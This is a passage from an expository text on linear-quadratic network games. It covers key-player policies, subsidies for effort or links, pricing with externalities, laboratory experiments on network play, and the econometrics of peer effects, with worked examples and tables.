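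Another policy is to remove someone from the network. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou use the term "key player" for the person whose removal reduces total effort the most once everyone else has adjusted. A formula identifies the key player, so we don't have to remove each person in turn and solve the game again.

Removing Tom has the same effect on everyone else as lowering his standalone return until he does nothing, because a neighbour who does nothing adds nothing to anyone's return. On the line, each unit off Tom's α lowers total effort by 1.714, his centrality, which Golub calls his "keyness". It lowers his own effort by 1.143. This is the discounted number of walks that start at Tom and end at Tom, including the walk of length zero. Bringing his effort down from 1.714 to zero therefore takes a cut of 1.714/1.143 = 1.5, and the cut lowers total effort by 1.5 × 1.714 = 2.571. In general,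 if everyone has α = 1, removing person i lowers total effort by

b_i²/m_ii,

where b_i is her centrality and m_ii is the discounted number of walks from her back to herself. Jackson and Zenou call this her intercentrality.

Ruth's centrality is 1.429 and her m_ii is 1.071, so removing her lowers total effort by 1.905. Recalculating effort without Tom and then without Ruth confirms both results. Without Tom, Ruth and Vera each exert an effort of 1, and the total falls from 4.571 to 2. Without Ruth, Tom and Vera form a pair and each exert 1.333, for a total of 2.667. Of the loss from removing Tom, 1.714 is his own effort and 0.857 is the resulting drop in Ruth's and Vera's effort.

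On the line, the key player is also the most active person, but this isn't true of every network. In the eleven-person network that Ballester and her co-authors used, Nina is linked to two people in each of two groups of five, and everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it.

| | Nina, φ = 0.1 | One of her contacts, φ = 0.1 | Nina, φ = 0.2 | One of her contacts, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
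| Effort | 1.75 | 1.88 | 8.33 | 9.17 |
| Walks back to herself, m_ii | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| Fall in total effort if she leaves | 2.92 | 3.28 | 41.7 | 40.3 |

Nina's contacts have five links each and she has four, so they always do more than she does. When φ is 0.1, it is also better to remove one of them than to remove her. When φ is 0.2, removing Nina is better, because long chains of influence matter much more and every chain between the two groups goes through her. Her contacts get more of their centrality than she does from walks that circle within their own group and return to them. Dividing by m_ii corrects for this, since removing a person destroys each walk only once, however many times it passes through her.

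The formula assumes that the remaining people keep their links and form no new ones. Jackson and Zenou therefore call removing the key player a short-term policy. If Nina's contacts in the two groups got to know each other after she left, part of the reduction would disappear.

### Paying for effort or paying for links

A planner who wants more activity can also pay people to form links, since a new link raises effort. *Network Interventions* compares this with paying for effort, using one budget for both. People choose their effort and their investment in each link at the same time. The strength of a link is the sum of what the two people invest in it. A link can also have a value of its own, v, which is positive if they enjoy each other's company and negative if they would rather keep apart. The planner wants to raise people's efforts, and the weight she gives each person doesn't matter.

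If v is zero or positive, the best policy doesn't pay for that link. If v is negative and Ruth and Tom both invest in the link, a policy that pays both of them for effort should also pay for the link.

Suppose Ruth and Tom each make an effort of 2, each unit of link strength adds one unit of a partner's effort to a person's marginal return, and investing g in a link costs 20g². Each of them then invests (2 × 2 + v)/40. If the planner pays Ruth a small extra amount r per unit of link strength, she invests r/40 more, which raises her marginal return and Tom's by 2r/40 = 0.05r each. Paying each of them 0.05r per unit of effort instead would have the same effect on both, and so on everyone else.

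The two policies therefore differ only in cost. The payments for effort cost 0.05r × 2 each for Ruth and Tom, or 0.2r in total. The payment for the link costs r times the link's strength, which comes to 0.25r if v = 1 and 0.15r if v = −1, so it costs more than the effort payments in the first case and less in the second. It is higher when Ruth and Tom like each other because the planner pays partly for a link they would have formed anyway, whereas the link is weak at the start when they don't. The cost of forming links doesn't affect the comparison, because a higher cost reduces the effect of both policies in the same proportion.

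This is true even though people invest too little in links, because each person bears the full cost of their own investment while both benefit from it. *Network Interventions* uses education as an example. The result is a reason to avoid programmes that encourage friendships between students who would get along anyway, but connecting students who would otherwise never meet can be worth paying for. The conclusion for links with a positive value also holds when payoffs aren't quadratic, as long as the cost of links rises steeply enough and the benefit from a partner's effort doesn't rise too steeply.

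The advice reverses if people choose their links without thinking about the game, for example if students pick friends for purely social reasons. Paying for effort then no longer strengthens links as well. When feedback is close to its limit, the best policy pays only for links. Efforts are then very large, so a payment per unit of effort is expensive, while a slightly stronger link lets each partner benefit a little more from the other's very large effort. The proof works only in the limit and requires the planner's budget to shrink towards zero, because otherwise she could raise effort without bound. A planner choosing between the two policies therefore needs to know why people form links, which is probably harder to find out than who is linked to whom.

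### What a seller charges people who influence each other

A firm that sells a product people like to use together, such as an online game, faces a similar problem, but its goal is profit. *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* (Candogan, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2011) studies a monopolist who sets a price for each customer, and the customers then decide how much to buy. A customer's payoff is the linear-quadratic one minus what she pays.

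The seller's best price for each customer starts from a base halfway between α and the unit cost. It adds a markup that rises with how much others influence the customer, because friends' use makes the product worth more to that customer. It subtracts a discount that rises with how much the customer influences others, especially central customers.

Suppose each unit that Ruth uses adds 0.4 to Tom's marginal return, and Tom's use doesn't affect hers. With α = 1 and no production costs, the base price is 0.5. The seller charges Ruth 0.375 and Tom 0.625, and each buys 0.625 units, so profit is 0.625. If the seller ignored the network and charged both 0.5, Ruth would buy 0.5 units and Tom 0.7, and profit would be 0.6.

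When influence is equally strong in both directions, the markup and the discount cancel out for every customer. On the line, Tom and his two neighbours influence each other equally, so he pays the same price as Ruth and Vera. The network still affects how much people buy, but the seller gains nothing from knowing it. For the symmetric pair with φ = 0.25, the seller charges each customer 0.5 per unit, while the planner would pay each customer 0.5 per unit, so a profit-maximising seller's pricing does not replace the corrective subsidy.

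The value of knowing the network therefore depends on how one-sided and how strong influence is. Suppose that in a star of a hundred people, the centre influences everyone else and nobody influences the centre. By the formula of Candogan and colleagues, a seller who takes the network into account earns 33 per cent more than one who ignores it if φ = 0.1, and a hundred times as much if φ = 0.2, just below the limit.

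Few sellers can set a separate price for every customer. For a seller who must charge everyone the same price, Candogan and colleagues give a quick method for finding the best one. It ranks customers by a measure based on centrality and checks, from the lowest up, whether the seller should stop serving each one. If the seller can choose only whom to offer a fixed discount, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their approximation method for this case is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least 88 per cent of the best profit, provided that no allocation of discounts would lose money.

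### When the planner doesn't know the network

Most of these policies require a map of who influences whom, and planners rarely have one. They may not know people's standalone returns either, but that matters less. Galeotti and colleagues consider a planner who knows only the distribution of the standalone returns and can add a fixed amount to each. Expected total payoff is half the sum, over the patterns, of A times the sum of the squared mean and the variance of the returns' component along each pattern. Adding fixed amounts changes the means but not the variances, so the planner should act as if everyone's return equalled its expected value.

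If the planner can also influence the variance, complements make common shocks more valuable than opposing ones. On the line, adding or subtracting one unit of the top pattern with equal probability raises expected total payoff by 1.20, compared with 0.27 for the bottom pattern.

A planner who can observe effort can set the corrective subsidy without knowing both the links and the standalone returns. If she knows the links and φ, she can pay each person, per unit of effort, φ times the link-weighted sum of her neighbours' efforts. That person's best response then becomes α + 2φ Σ_j g_ij a_j, which is the planner's condition. A planner who knows only the standalone returns can pay each person ¼(a − α)², where a is her effort. The marginal payment is then ½(a − α), which equals the corrective subsidy at the optimum, so her best response again matches the planner's condition. This rule assumes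 that links are equally strong in both directions. It also gives people a reason to understate their α, since a lower reported α would bring a larger payment. *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games* (2022) studies how a regulator can steer players to the welfare optimum, and likewise finds that the form of the intervention has to depend on what the regulator knows.

A planner may be able to target people by eigenvector centrality without knowing the actual network. *Targeted Intervention in Random Graphs* (Brown and Patange, 2020) assumes that links form independently and that the planner knows only the probability of each link. The planner then uses the top eigenvector of the matrix of link probabilities in place of that of the actual network. If everyone's chance of a link with someone is proportional to that person's popularity, this means raising people's returns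 in proportion to their expected number of friends. The paper also gives ways to estimate the eigenvector from samples when the planner doesn't know the probabilities, for example by asking people to name a random friend.

The method is provably close to optimal for almost every network that could arise, if the budget is large and the network is dense and well connected. But the conditions in the proof are far too demanding for real networks. The guarantee of 90 per cent of the best possible payoff applies only if the most popular person's expected number of friends exceeds ten billion. The evidence that the method works in practice comes from Brown and Patange's simulations, in which it did quite well on artificial and real networks with modest budgets.

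A planner who sees one network may want to know the process behind it, perhaps to plan for other networks of the same kind. Parise and Ozdaglar worked out interventions for very large networks from a graphon, a function that gives the probability of a link between any two types of people. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) extends this to a planner who has to estimate the graphon from a single observed network.

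*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) studies a planner who knows neither the network nor people's private costs. She sets a price for each of several activities, and each price is the same for everyone. With one activity and identical people, the gain from a higher price depends on the average of everyone's squared centrality. On the line this is 2.94 for Tom and 2.04 for each of the others, or 2.34 on average. The planner can estimate such an average by sampling. In each round she picks a person, follows a short chain of links from that person, asks for a local report on the proposed price change, and adjusts the price a little.

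The number of people the planner has to ask depends on how varied the network and people's preferences are, not directly on the size of the population. In a test on a network of 317,080 co-authors, the method came close to the best total payoff with 316 to 1,572 times fewer exchanges between people than other methods that work without a central map.

The people the planner asks may lie to move the price in their favour. But whether someone would gain from appearing more or less keen on an activity depends on whether more of their centrality comes from walks that lead back to them or from walks that end at other people. Someone who doesn't know the network can't tell which contributes more, and Zhang and colleagues use this uncertainty to encourage honest reports. This would presumably work less well among a few colleagues who all know one another. Because everyone faces the same prices, the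 planner also can't pay Tom more than Ruth.

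## What people do in laboratory network games

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the payoffs and the links, so she can calculate the equilibrium before anyone plays. Participants earn money according to their payoffs, and the experimenter measures how close their choices come to the equilibrium.

### Effort on a circle, a wheel and two larger networks

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, ran the linear-quadratic game online with 234 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group played 40 rounds on one network, and the computer randomly reassigned players' positions every round. Players had 20 seconds to choose an effort between 0 and 100, then saw their own earnings and their neighbours' efforts. The standalone return was 20, and φ was 0.1 on every network except the largest, where it was ⅙.

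Two of the networks had nine positions. One was a circle, and the other was a wheel, with eight people in a circle and a hub linked to all of them. The 15-position network had two tightly linked clusters with a single person between them, and the 21-position network had two clusters with a chain of three people between them.

| Network | Position | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, last ten rounds |
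|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Anyone | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel | Hub | 44 | 51.0 |
| Wheel | Rim | 31 | 34.9 |
| 15 positions | Inside a cluster | 38 | 39.2 |
| 15 positions | Between the clusters | 28 | 29.9 |
| 15 positions | Edge of a cluster | 28 | 27.9 |
| 21 positions | Inside a cluster | 77 | 79.0 |
| 21 positions | Inside a cluster, linked to the chain | 78 | 79.4 |
| 21 positions | Either end of the chain | 38 | 40.8 |
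| 21 positions | Middle of the chain | 33 | 39.0 |
| 21 positions | Edge of a cluster | 33 | 34.6 |

On the circle, a planner would want everyone to choose an effort of 33, so people ended up about halfway between the equilibrium and the optimum. On the wheel, the planner would want 100 from the hub and about 66 from the rim, but people stayed much closer to the equilibrium. On the 15-position network, efforts of 100 inside the clusters and 60 elsewhere would have more than doubled the total payoff, but people's efforts almost exactly matched the equilibrium. Gallo and Yan call effort above the equilibrium a collaborative norm. They think this norm is easy to establish when everyone is in the same position and hard when people would have to raise their efforts by different amounts.

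The extra effort on the circle did not raise people's payoffs. If everyone had chosen 29.3, each would have earned 328 points a round instead of the equilibrium 312. But efforts varied, with a standard deviation of 7.6, and because the cost of effort is quadratic, variation of that size lowers the average payoff by about 29 points a round if neighbours' efforts vary independently. Gallo and Yan found that total payoffs were about the same as in equilibrium on the circle and the wheel, and lower than in equilibrium on the two larger networks.

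The match with equilibrium on the larger networks is less precise than it sounds. With only six sessions per network, the test that Gallo and Yan used can detect a difference only if nearly all the sessions fall on the same side of equilibrium. The hub's average of 51 is seven points above equilibrium, but the difference is not statistically significant. The average is above equilibrium in ten of the eleven positions in the table, mostly by a little. The larger networks also had fewer players than positions, with nine people playing the 15-position network and twelve the 21-position one, so some choices counted in both clusters. *Efficiency and Equilibrium in Network Games* (2023), the journal version, has the same main findings.

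### Counting links or following centrality

Gallo and Yan designed the 21-position network to test whether better-connected people work harder because they respond to the whole network, as centrality requires, or because they just count their own links. The person in the middle of the chain has two links, both to people whose effort is only 38, so her equilibrium effort is 20 + (38 + 38)/6, or about 33. Someone at the edge of a cluster has one link, to a person whose effort is 77, so her equilibrium effort is 20 + 77/6, also about 33. People at the ends of the chain have two links, like the person in the middle, but their equilibrium effort is 38.

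People in the middle of the chain behaved like the others with two links. Their effort averaged 39.0, compared with 40.8 at the ends of the chain and 34.6 at the edges. Gallo and Yan compared these three positions in a regression and found that the number of links predicted effort, while centrality added no predictive power. They also asked people how they had chosen. Of the 113 who answered after playing on the two larger networks, about two thirds said they had gone by their number of links, and nobody mentioned their neighbours' links.

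The behavioural evidence comes mainly from one position, though. Each of the twelve players was in the middle of the chain only three or four times in 40 rounds. Over all rounds, the middle and the edges differed by 4.5 points (p = 0.068).

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, made the same comparison on a branching network of 25 people and found the opposite. Three people with three links each were more central than two people with four each. In the complements game, all three chose significantly higher efforts than the two with more links.

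The feedback may explain the difference. Choi and colleagues showed everyone the choices and payoffs of all 25 positions after each period, so a person who moved to a new position could look up what its last occupant had done and earned. Gallo and Yan's players saw only their own neighbours. Someone who is rarely in a position and has 20 seconds to decide may well base the choice on its number of links.

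### Twenty-five people in a core and a periphery

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiment at the University of Nottingham. It had four treatments, each with eight groups of 25 people who played for 40 periods and changed positions at random after each one. They chose efforts between 0 and 40, with a standalone return of 10. Efforts were complements in two treatments (φ = 0.1) and substitutes in the other two (φ = −0.1). In each pair, one treatment used a core-periphery network and the other used a random network in which no two people had the same centrality.

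In the core-periphery network, five core members are all linked to one another, and each is also linked to four people in the periphery who have no other links. Under complements, equilibrium effort is 25 in the core and 12.5 in the periphery. In the last ten periods, core members chose about 21.3 and people in the periphery about 12.9, according to the line that Choi and colleagues fitted to the averages. The line's slope is 0.67, so when equilibrium effort differed by 1 between two positions, actual effort differed by only about two thirds.

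| Game and network | Slope of actual on equilibrium effort | Earnings compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, core-periphery | 0.67 | Lower |
| Complements, random network | 0.65 | Higher |
| Substitutes, core-periphery | 0.88 | Lower |
| Substitutes, random network | 0.68 | Lower |

Under complements, people in every position on the random network exerted more effort than in equilibrium. Fitted effort rises from about 16 for the least central person (equilibrium 11.5) to about 24 for the most central (equilibrium 23.2). The extra effort benefited neighbours, so the group earned more than in equilibrium. In the core-periphery network, the core exerted less effort than in equilibrium and earned much less, while the periphery earned about as much as predicted. If everyone in the core chose 21.3 and everyone in the periphery chose 12.9, the group would earn 9 per cent less than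 in equilibrium.

Core members who cared about the group's total would have chosen more than 25, not less. The formula for the social optimum, which Choi and colleagues also give, yields 450 in the core and 100 in the periphery of this network, far above the permitted maximum of 40. These values are so large because 2φμ₁ is 0.97, just under its limit of 1. With choices capped at 40, the optimum is 40 in the core and 18 in the periphery, and the group would earn 42 per cent more than in equilibrium.

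### Copying whoever earned most

If people best responded to the previous period's choices, they would reach equilibrium within about ten periods. Adding random errors to best responses does not produce the flat slope either. Choi and colleagues therefore propose that people imitate each other. In the simplest version, each person copies the previous period's choice of whoever earned the most among those with the same centrality.

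If all five core members are at the equilibrium effort of 25 and one tries 24, her payoff falls only from 312.5 to 312, since 25 was her best response. The other four now have a neighbour who does less, so their payoffs fall to 310. She then earns the most in the core, so the others copy her and effort drifts down. It stops falling at about 21.2, where a little more effort by one core member would raise her own payoff by as much as each of the others'.

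People in the periphery are not linked to each other. A peripheral player who moves away from her best response lowers her own payoff and nobody copies her, so the periphery settles at its best response to the core, 12.1. The values of 21.2 for the core and 12.1 for the periphery are close to the 21.3 and 12.9 in the experiment.

On the random network no two people have the same centrality, so the full version of the rule lets a person weigh everybody's last choice, with more weight on people in similar positions and people with high earnings. High earners are mostly more central than she is, so copying them pushes her effort above her own equilibrium. Choi and colleagues estimated the weights from all four treatments together. Under complements, the simulated slopes are 0.75 on the core-periphery network and 0.50 on the random one, against 0.67 and 0.65 in the data. The rule gets the direction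 right in both cases but doesn't fit the sizes especially well, even though the weights were chosen to fit these same data.

One further treatment by Choi and colleagues does not fit the imitation explanation well. They hid other people's payoffs, so that nobody could tell whom to copy, and the slope stayed below 1 in all four games. They suggest that people may imitate even without knowing who earns most. In another treatment, each person kept one position for all 40 periods. The slope was below 1 in three games but above 1 in the game with complements on the random network, where people who stay put have less reason to learn from others in similar positions.

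By the end of 2024 the same four economists had a different explanation. In *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue that people adjust too little to differences between positions and lean towards choices that generally pay well, even when those choices are wrong for their own position. Such weak adjustment is also common outside networks. *Behavioral Attenuation* describes 30 experiments on many kinds of economic decisions. In every problem with an objectively correct answer, people responded too little to the relevant facts.

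### Why one experiment matched the equilibrium and the other did not

Effort rose about one for one with equilibrium effort on Gallo and Yan's larger networks, but only about two thirds as much in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. The strength of feedback cannot explain the difference, since φμ₁ is about 0.44 on the 15-position network and 0.48 on the core-periphery one. The number of different positions cannot explain it either, because the core-periphery network has only two and effort rose as slowly with equilibrium effort there as on the random network.

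The slope stayed flat even when Choi and colleagues hid other people's payoffs, which make copying easy. Seeing those payoffs may therefore not explain the difference from Gallo and Yan's experiment, where players saw only their own. Choi and colleagues' players could still see all 25 efforts, which may have pulled them towards a common level. Gallo and Yan's players saw only their neighbours' efforts, which are what a person needs to calculate her best response. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying only whose efforts people can see.

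Group size may explain why people on the circle put in more effort than the equilibrium level. Nine people who play together for 40 rounds in identical positions can learn that everyone gains if all do more. Someone who raises her effort also affects two of the eight people she will keep playing with, whereas in a group of 25 one person's example is barely noticeable.

### When people also choose their links

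In *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, participants formed their own links and chose their efforts. Their efforts were above the equilibrium level for the network they had formed, but they earned less than in equilibrium because they formed too few links. Lower linking costs did not significantly raise the number of links, and larger groups lost more.

Alapini, Djima and Zhazhin (2026), in *A comment on "Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games"*, replicated the original study and found that effort was 38 to 97 per cent above the equilibrium level, depending on the treatment. The complete network appeared in about a quarter of final rounds in groups of five and almost never in groups of nine.

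The missing links are harder to explain because people worked so hard. A link's value rises with the product of the partners' efforts, so a link between two people who both work 38 per cent more than in equilibrium is worth 1.9 times its equilibrium value. Either people didn't see how much their own extra effort raised the value of a link, or they didn't trust the partner to keep working.

### When people know only how many links they have

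In the experiments with fixed networks, everyone could see who was linked to whom. But people often know how many friends they have without knowing how many friends those friends have. Galeotti, Goyal, Jackson, Vega-Redondo and Yariv modelled this case in 2010. An agent in their model knows how many links she has and how likely each possible network is, but not which network she is in or who her neighbours are. Her strategy can therefore depend only on her number of links.

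Under complements, their model has an equilibrium in which agents act if they have at least a certain number of links. Agents with more links can expect more active neighbours, so acting is worth more to them. If better-connected networks become more likely, this cut-off falls. Under substitutes, only agents with few links act, because those with many can count on a neighbour to do it for them.

There can also be fewer equilibria when people know only their own number of links, because they cannot condition their choices on exactly which neighbours are active. When people know the network, this conditioning supports many different patterns.

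*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of the model with 580 participants in three sets of experiments. In the game of complements, each person chose whether to be active. Staying inactive earned 50 and being active earned 33.33 for each active neighbour, so being active earned more only if at least two neighbours were active.

The first set used three networks of five people. The first network was a line. The second added a link between the second and fourth people, so that the middle three formed a triangle. The third was the second with one side of the triangle removed. In the first and third networks, the only equilibrium is for nobody to be active, because activity unravels from the ends, as it did for Otto and Nina on the messaging system. The second network has another equilibrium, in which the middle three are active and earn 66.67 each.

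When participants knew the network, they mostly reached the better equilibrium if there was one. In the triangle network, the middle three players were active 74 per cent of the time. The computer drew players from four groups of ten, and three of these groups coordinated well. In the other two networks, participants chose to be inactive 96 per cent of the time, which is the equilibrium choice.

In other sessions participants knew only their own number of links and the probability that they were in the triangle network. If everyone with two or more links is active and the probability of the triangle network is 20 per cent, a participant with two links can expect 1.33 active neighbours. Activity would earn her 44.4, less than the safe payoff of 50. If the probability is 80 per cent, she can expect 1.75 active neighbours and earn 58.3. The equilibrium with active players therefore exists only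 when the probability is 80 per cent.

| Share of choices to be active | Triangle network 20 per cent likely | Triangle network 80 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| People with one link | 2% | 2% |
| People with two links | 18% | 31% |
| People with three links | 44% | 51% |

As the model predicts, people with more links were more often active, and people with two or three links were more often active when the better-connected network was more likely. But most people with two links stayed inactive even when an equilibrium with higher payoffs was available, and attempts to reach it during the session mostly failed. Charness and colleagues then ran sessions in which the triangle network was 95 per cent likely. By the same calculation, a person with two links could now expect 64.3 from activity, nearly as much as if the network were certain. They concluded from these sessions that even slight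 uncertainty about the network pushes people towards the safe choice.

The remaining experiments used five-person networks with an extra link and networks of 20 people, which have several equilibria under complements. People reached the better equilibrium more often on networks with more links and more triangles, and people with more links were active more often. A triangle helps because each member needs only the other two, while a person in a sparse network depends on people who depend on others she cannot see.

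Under complements, participants who knew the network did not choose the outcome that rare mistakes favour in the long run, where nobody is active. Under substitutes, they did choose the safer outcome. As with a book that friends can lend each other, people in that game had access if they or a neighbour were active. Access was worth 100 and being active cost 50. Two active people were enough to give all five access, for a total of 400, but groups settled on a pattern with three, which earned 350. If one of the three stopped, only she was worse off, whereas if one of the two stopped, her neighbours lost out as well. Charness and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that nobody loses from the better outcome under complements, while under substitutes different people prefer different equilibria.

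Reaching the better equilibrium in the triangle network is also easier than working harder on the circle, where anyone who does 33 would gain by doing less.

### Taking friends for the whole population

In the most recent experiment, people know the network but see only part of what others do. In almost any network, people's friends have more links, on average, than people in general, which sociologists call the friendship paradox. On the line of Ruth, Tom and Vera, the average person has 1.33 links, but Tom, the only friend of Ruth and Vera, has two. If people with more links also do more, someone who judges everyone by her friends will tend to overestimate how much people do.

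Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, tested this with 320 people in groups of 20. Each person chose a number from 0 to 30. Her best choice was halfway between the average choice of the other 19 and a reference value, which was 0 for someone with one link and rose by 10 with each further link, up to 30. Choices were therefore complements, but neighbours' choices affected her payoff no more than anyone else's. Everyone knew the whole network and how the payoffs worked. In half of the groups people saw only their neighbours' latest choices, and in the other half they saw everybody's.

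| Number of links | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice, seeing neighbours only | 8.7 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
| Average choice, seeing everyone | 7.5 | 12.1 | 16.6 | 21.3 |
| Earnings, seeing neighbours only | 26.8 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| Earnings, seeing everyone | 28.1 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.6 |

The table covers the first ten rounds. People who saw only their neighbours chose higher numbers at every number of links, and nearly all of them earned less. Their choices were on average only 0.1 below the best response to their neighbours' average, but 1.1 above the best response to the true average. So they treated their neighbours as typical, although the map in front of them showed otherwise.

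Complementarity makes the error larger. If everyone overestimates the average by 1, each person's choice rises by half a point at first and, with a social multiplier of 2, by a full point in the end. The loss comes from misjudging what others do and from ordinary errors in choosing. None of it comes from people ignoring their effect on others, because everyone earns the maximum of 30 at this game's equilibrium.

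Participants did not overcome the bias with experience. After ten rounds, half of them moved to a position with a different number of links, and after twenty they moved back. Neither they nor those who stayed in place got significantly closer to the correct response. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection corrected for the bias somewhat better.

In a companion experiment on a simple symmetric network of nine people, participants showed little bias unless they knew neither the network nor one another's payoffs. The error therefore seems to grow when a network is too complicated for people to work out what lies beyond their own friends. The gap between the two groups in the table is 1.3 to 1.8 points, smaller than the 2.3 to 3.1 points it would be if everyone put their neighbours' average into the formula.

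## Evidence from schools, crime, science and markets

Outside the laboratory, a researcher may see only that students whose friends belong to many clubs tend to belong to many themselves. This pattern could have several causes.

### Why friends act alike

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski distinguished three reasons why friends may behave alike. In an endogenous effect, which is the strategic complementarity, Ruth joins more clubs because her friends have joined and a club is more fun with friends in it. In an exogenous effect, she joins because of what her friends are like, for example because Tom's parents know the people who run the clubs. In a correlated effect, her friends have no influence on her. She and her friends may go to a school with many clubs, or sociable students may make friends with one another.

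Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, write the first two effects into one equation:

a_i = c + φā_i + γx_i + δx̄_i + e_i.

Here a_i is the number of clubs student i joins, ā_i is her friends' average, x_i is her background, such as her parents' income, and x̄_i is her friends' average background. The constant c is the same for everyone, and e_i is everything the researcher does not observe. The endogenous effect is φ and the exogenous effect is δ. This is the linear game in which people respond to their neighbours' average, and everything except φā_i is the standalone return.

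Suppose that everyone in a class responds to the average of the whole class. Averaging the equation over the class shows that, chance aside, the average number of clubs depends only on the average background. Putting that back into the equation gives

a_i = constant + γx_i + [(φγ + δ)/(1 − φ)]x̄.

The data therefore give γ and the number in square brackets, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns γ, φ and δ. Suppose both numbers are 1. Then φ could be 0.5 and δ zero, so that students respond to each other's clubs, or φ could be zero and δ could be 1, so that they respond only to each other's parents. A campaign that gives every student a reason to join one more club would lead each to join two more in the first case and one more in the second. Manski called this the reflection problem, because average behaviour moves with average background as a reflection moves with the person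 in front of the mirror.

### What friends of friends reveal

On the line, Ruth and Vera are both friends with Tom but not with each other. Suppose Vera's parents become richer, which raises her x by 1, and γ is again 1. If φ is 0.5 and δ is zero, Tom joins 0.33 more clubs and Ruth joins 0.17 more. If φ is zero and δ is 1, Tom joins 0.5 more and Ruth joins none. Vera's background affects Ruth only through the number of clubs Tom joins, so Ruth's increase divided by Tom's is φ for any γ and δ, as long as Tom responds to Vera at all. Economists call Vera's background an instrument for Tom's action because it changes that action and affects Ruth in no other way.

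The backgrounds of peers' peers cannot serve as an instrument within a single class, because a classmate's classmates are also the student's own. Bramoullé and colleagues show that when friendships are mutual, a researcher can separate the effect of friends' behaviour from the effect of their backgrounds if at least one person has a friend's friend who is not her own friend. Separate groups are also enough if they differ in size. A student's background influences her peers, whose behaviour in turn influences her, and this feedback is stronger in small groups.

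Schools also differ in ways that no survey records. A researcher can remove these differences by comparing each student with the average of her network, but this loses some information. The line of three is then too small, because comparisons within it yield two numbers for three unknowns. If Nina joins the line as a friend of Vera's, the method works again, as it does whenever two people in a network are at least three links apart. Bramoullé and colleagues also checked the networks of four, five and six people and found that the method failed for relatively few of them, all highly symmetric.

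They applied it to Add Health, a survey of American secondary-school students from 1994–95 on which much of this literature relies. Students named up to five male and five female best friends. Using data on 55,208 students, they estimated φ for membership of clubs and similar organisations at 0.47, with a standard error of 0.26. This implies a social multiplier of 1.9, but the 95 per cent interval for φ runs from just below zero to 0.97, so the multiplier could be between about 1 and 30.

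Simulations of a school with 240 students help explain why even a large sample gives such an imprecise estimate. When φ is 0.47, the standard error of the estimate is 0.01 if 1 per cent of all pairs of students are friends, 0.23 if 5 per cent are, and 1.1 if 20 per cent are. The error grows because, when friendships are more common, few students have friends of friends who are not already close to them in other ways.

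The method also takes friendships as given. If sociable students choose sociable friends and the survey doesn't measure sociability, then Vera's background gives information about the kind of person Tom is friends with, and so about Ruth. Bramoullé and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates would be wrong in that case. Comparing students within a school doesn't help, because students choose their friends within the school.

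### Angrist's objection

Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, argued that many estimates of peer effects largely reflect arithmetic. If a researcher regresses students' test scores on their class averages, the slope is exactly 1 regardless of how students influence one another, because students in a class with an average of 70 score 70 on average.

Glaeser and colleagues measured the social multiplier by comparing groups with individuals. This method has a related weakness, because errors in the data can produce an apparent multiplier where there is no social influence. Suppose parents' schooling raises students' results one for one, students don't influence each other, and they misreport their parents' schooling. True schooling has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 lies between classes, and the errors have a variance of 0.25. Comparing individual students gives a coefficient of 1/1.25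 = 0.8, because the errors lower it. Averaging over classes of 25 students cancels most of the errors, and the coefficient rises to 0.97. The ratio of the class coefficient to the individual one is 1.21, which looks like a social multiplier.

Assigning students to classes at random removes the selection of friends, but a smaller problem remains because a student can't be her own classmate. If a school draws its classes from a pool of ten students and one of them scores 9 points above the pool's average, the other nine average 1 point below it. Good students therefore get slightly weaker classmates, on average, than weak students do, which lowers the estimated peer effect.

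Angrist most trusts studies that change peers' characteristics in ways unrelated to the student's own. In his reading, such studies have "mostly uncovered little" that matters socially.

A student's own ability strongly affects her results, so γ is large. If students' efforts were strong complements, with φ at 0.5, for example, and δ at zero, the average ability of her class would matter as much to her results as her own ability does. A small effect of classmates' ability is hard to reconcile with strong complementarity, unless able classmates also do some harm in another way, or students respond mainly to a few friends.

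Feld and Zölitz (2014), in *On the Nature of Peer Effects in Academic Achievement*, studied university students who were randomly assigned to sections, and used a placebo analysis to estimate how much bias the mechanisms Angrist described would produce. They still found that better section-mates raised grades slightly on average, but low-ability students did worse among high-ability students.

Others have turned the criticism into conditions for good estimates. *The Use of Instrumental Variables in Peer Effects Models* (2019) repeats a condition that Angrist also derived. If a researcher uses the average of some characteristic among a student's peers as an instrument, that characteristic must vary within peer groups as well as between them. For example, if all the parents in a class earn the same, the average parental income of a student's peers equals the student's own.

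A third answer relies on networks. In their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) conclude that networks generally solve the reflection problem when there are no correlated effects, even if responses are not linear. For correlated effects they list four approaches: random peers, random shocks to some of the peers, explicit models of how links form, and data that follow the same people over time. The friends-of-friends method avoids the arithmetic of the class average because two students in the same class have different friends. It is still vulnerable to errors in the data, since a friend whom a student forgets to name can be wrongly counted as a friend of a friend.

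### School results and centrality

The linear-quadratic game predicts that friends' efforts are correlated and, if people respond to the sum of their friends' efforts, that effort rises with Katz-Bonacich centrality. Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou (2009) tested the centrality prediction in *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education*, using the friendships and school grades of about 12,000 Add Health students. They controlled for the students' own characteristics and for unobserved differences between networks. An increase of one standard deviation in centrality was associated with an increase in school performance of a little more than 7 per cent of a standard deviation.

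This effect is small and would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile. The estimate depends on the assumption that, after these controls, central students don't differ from others in ways that affect their grades.

### The average, the sum or the best friend

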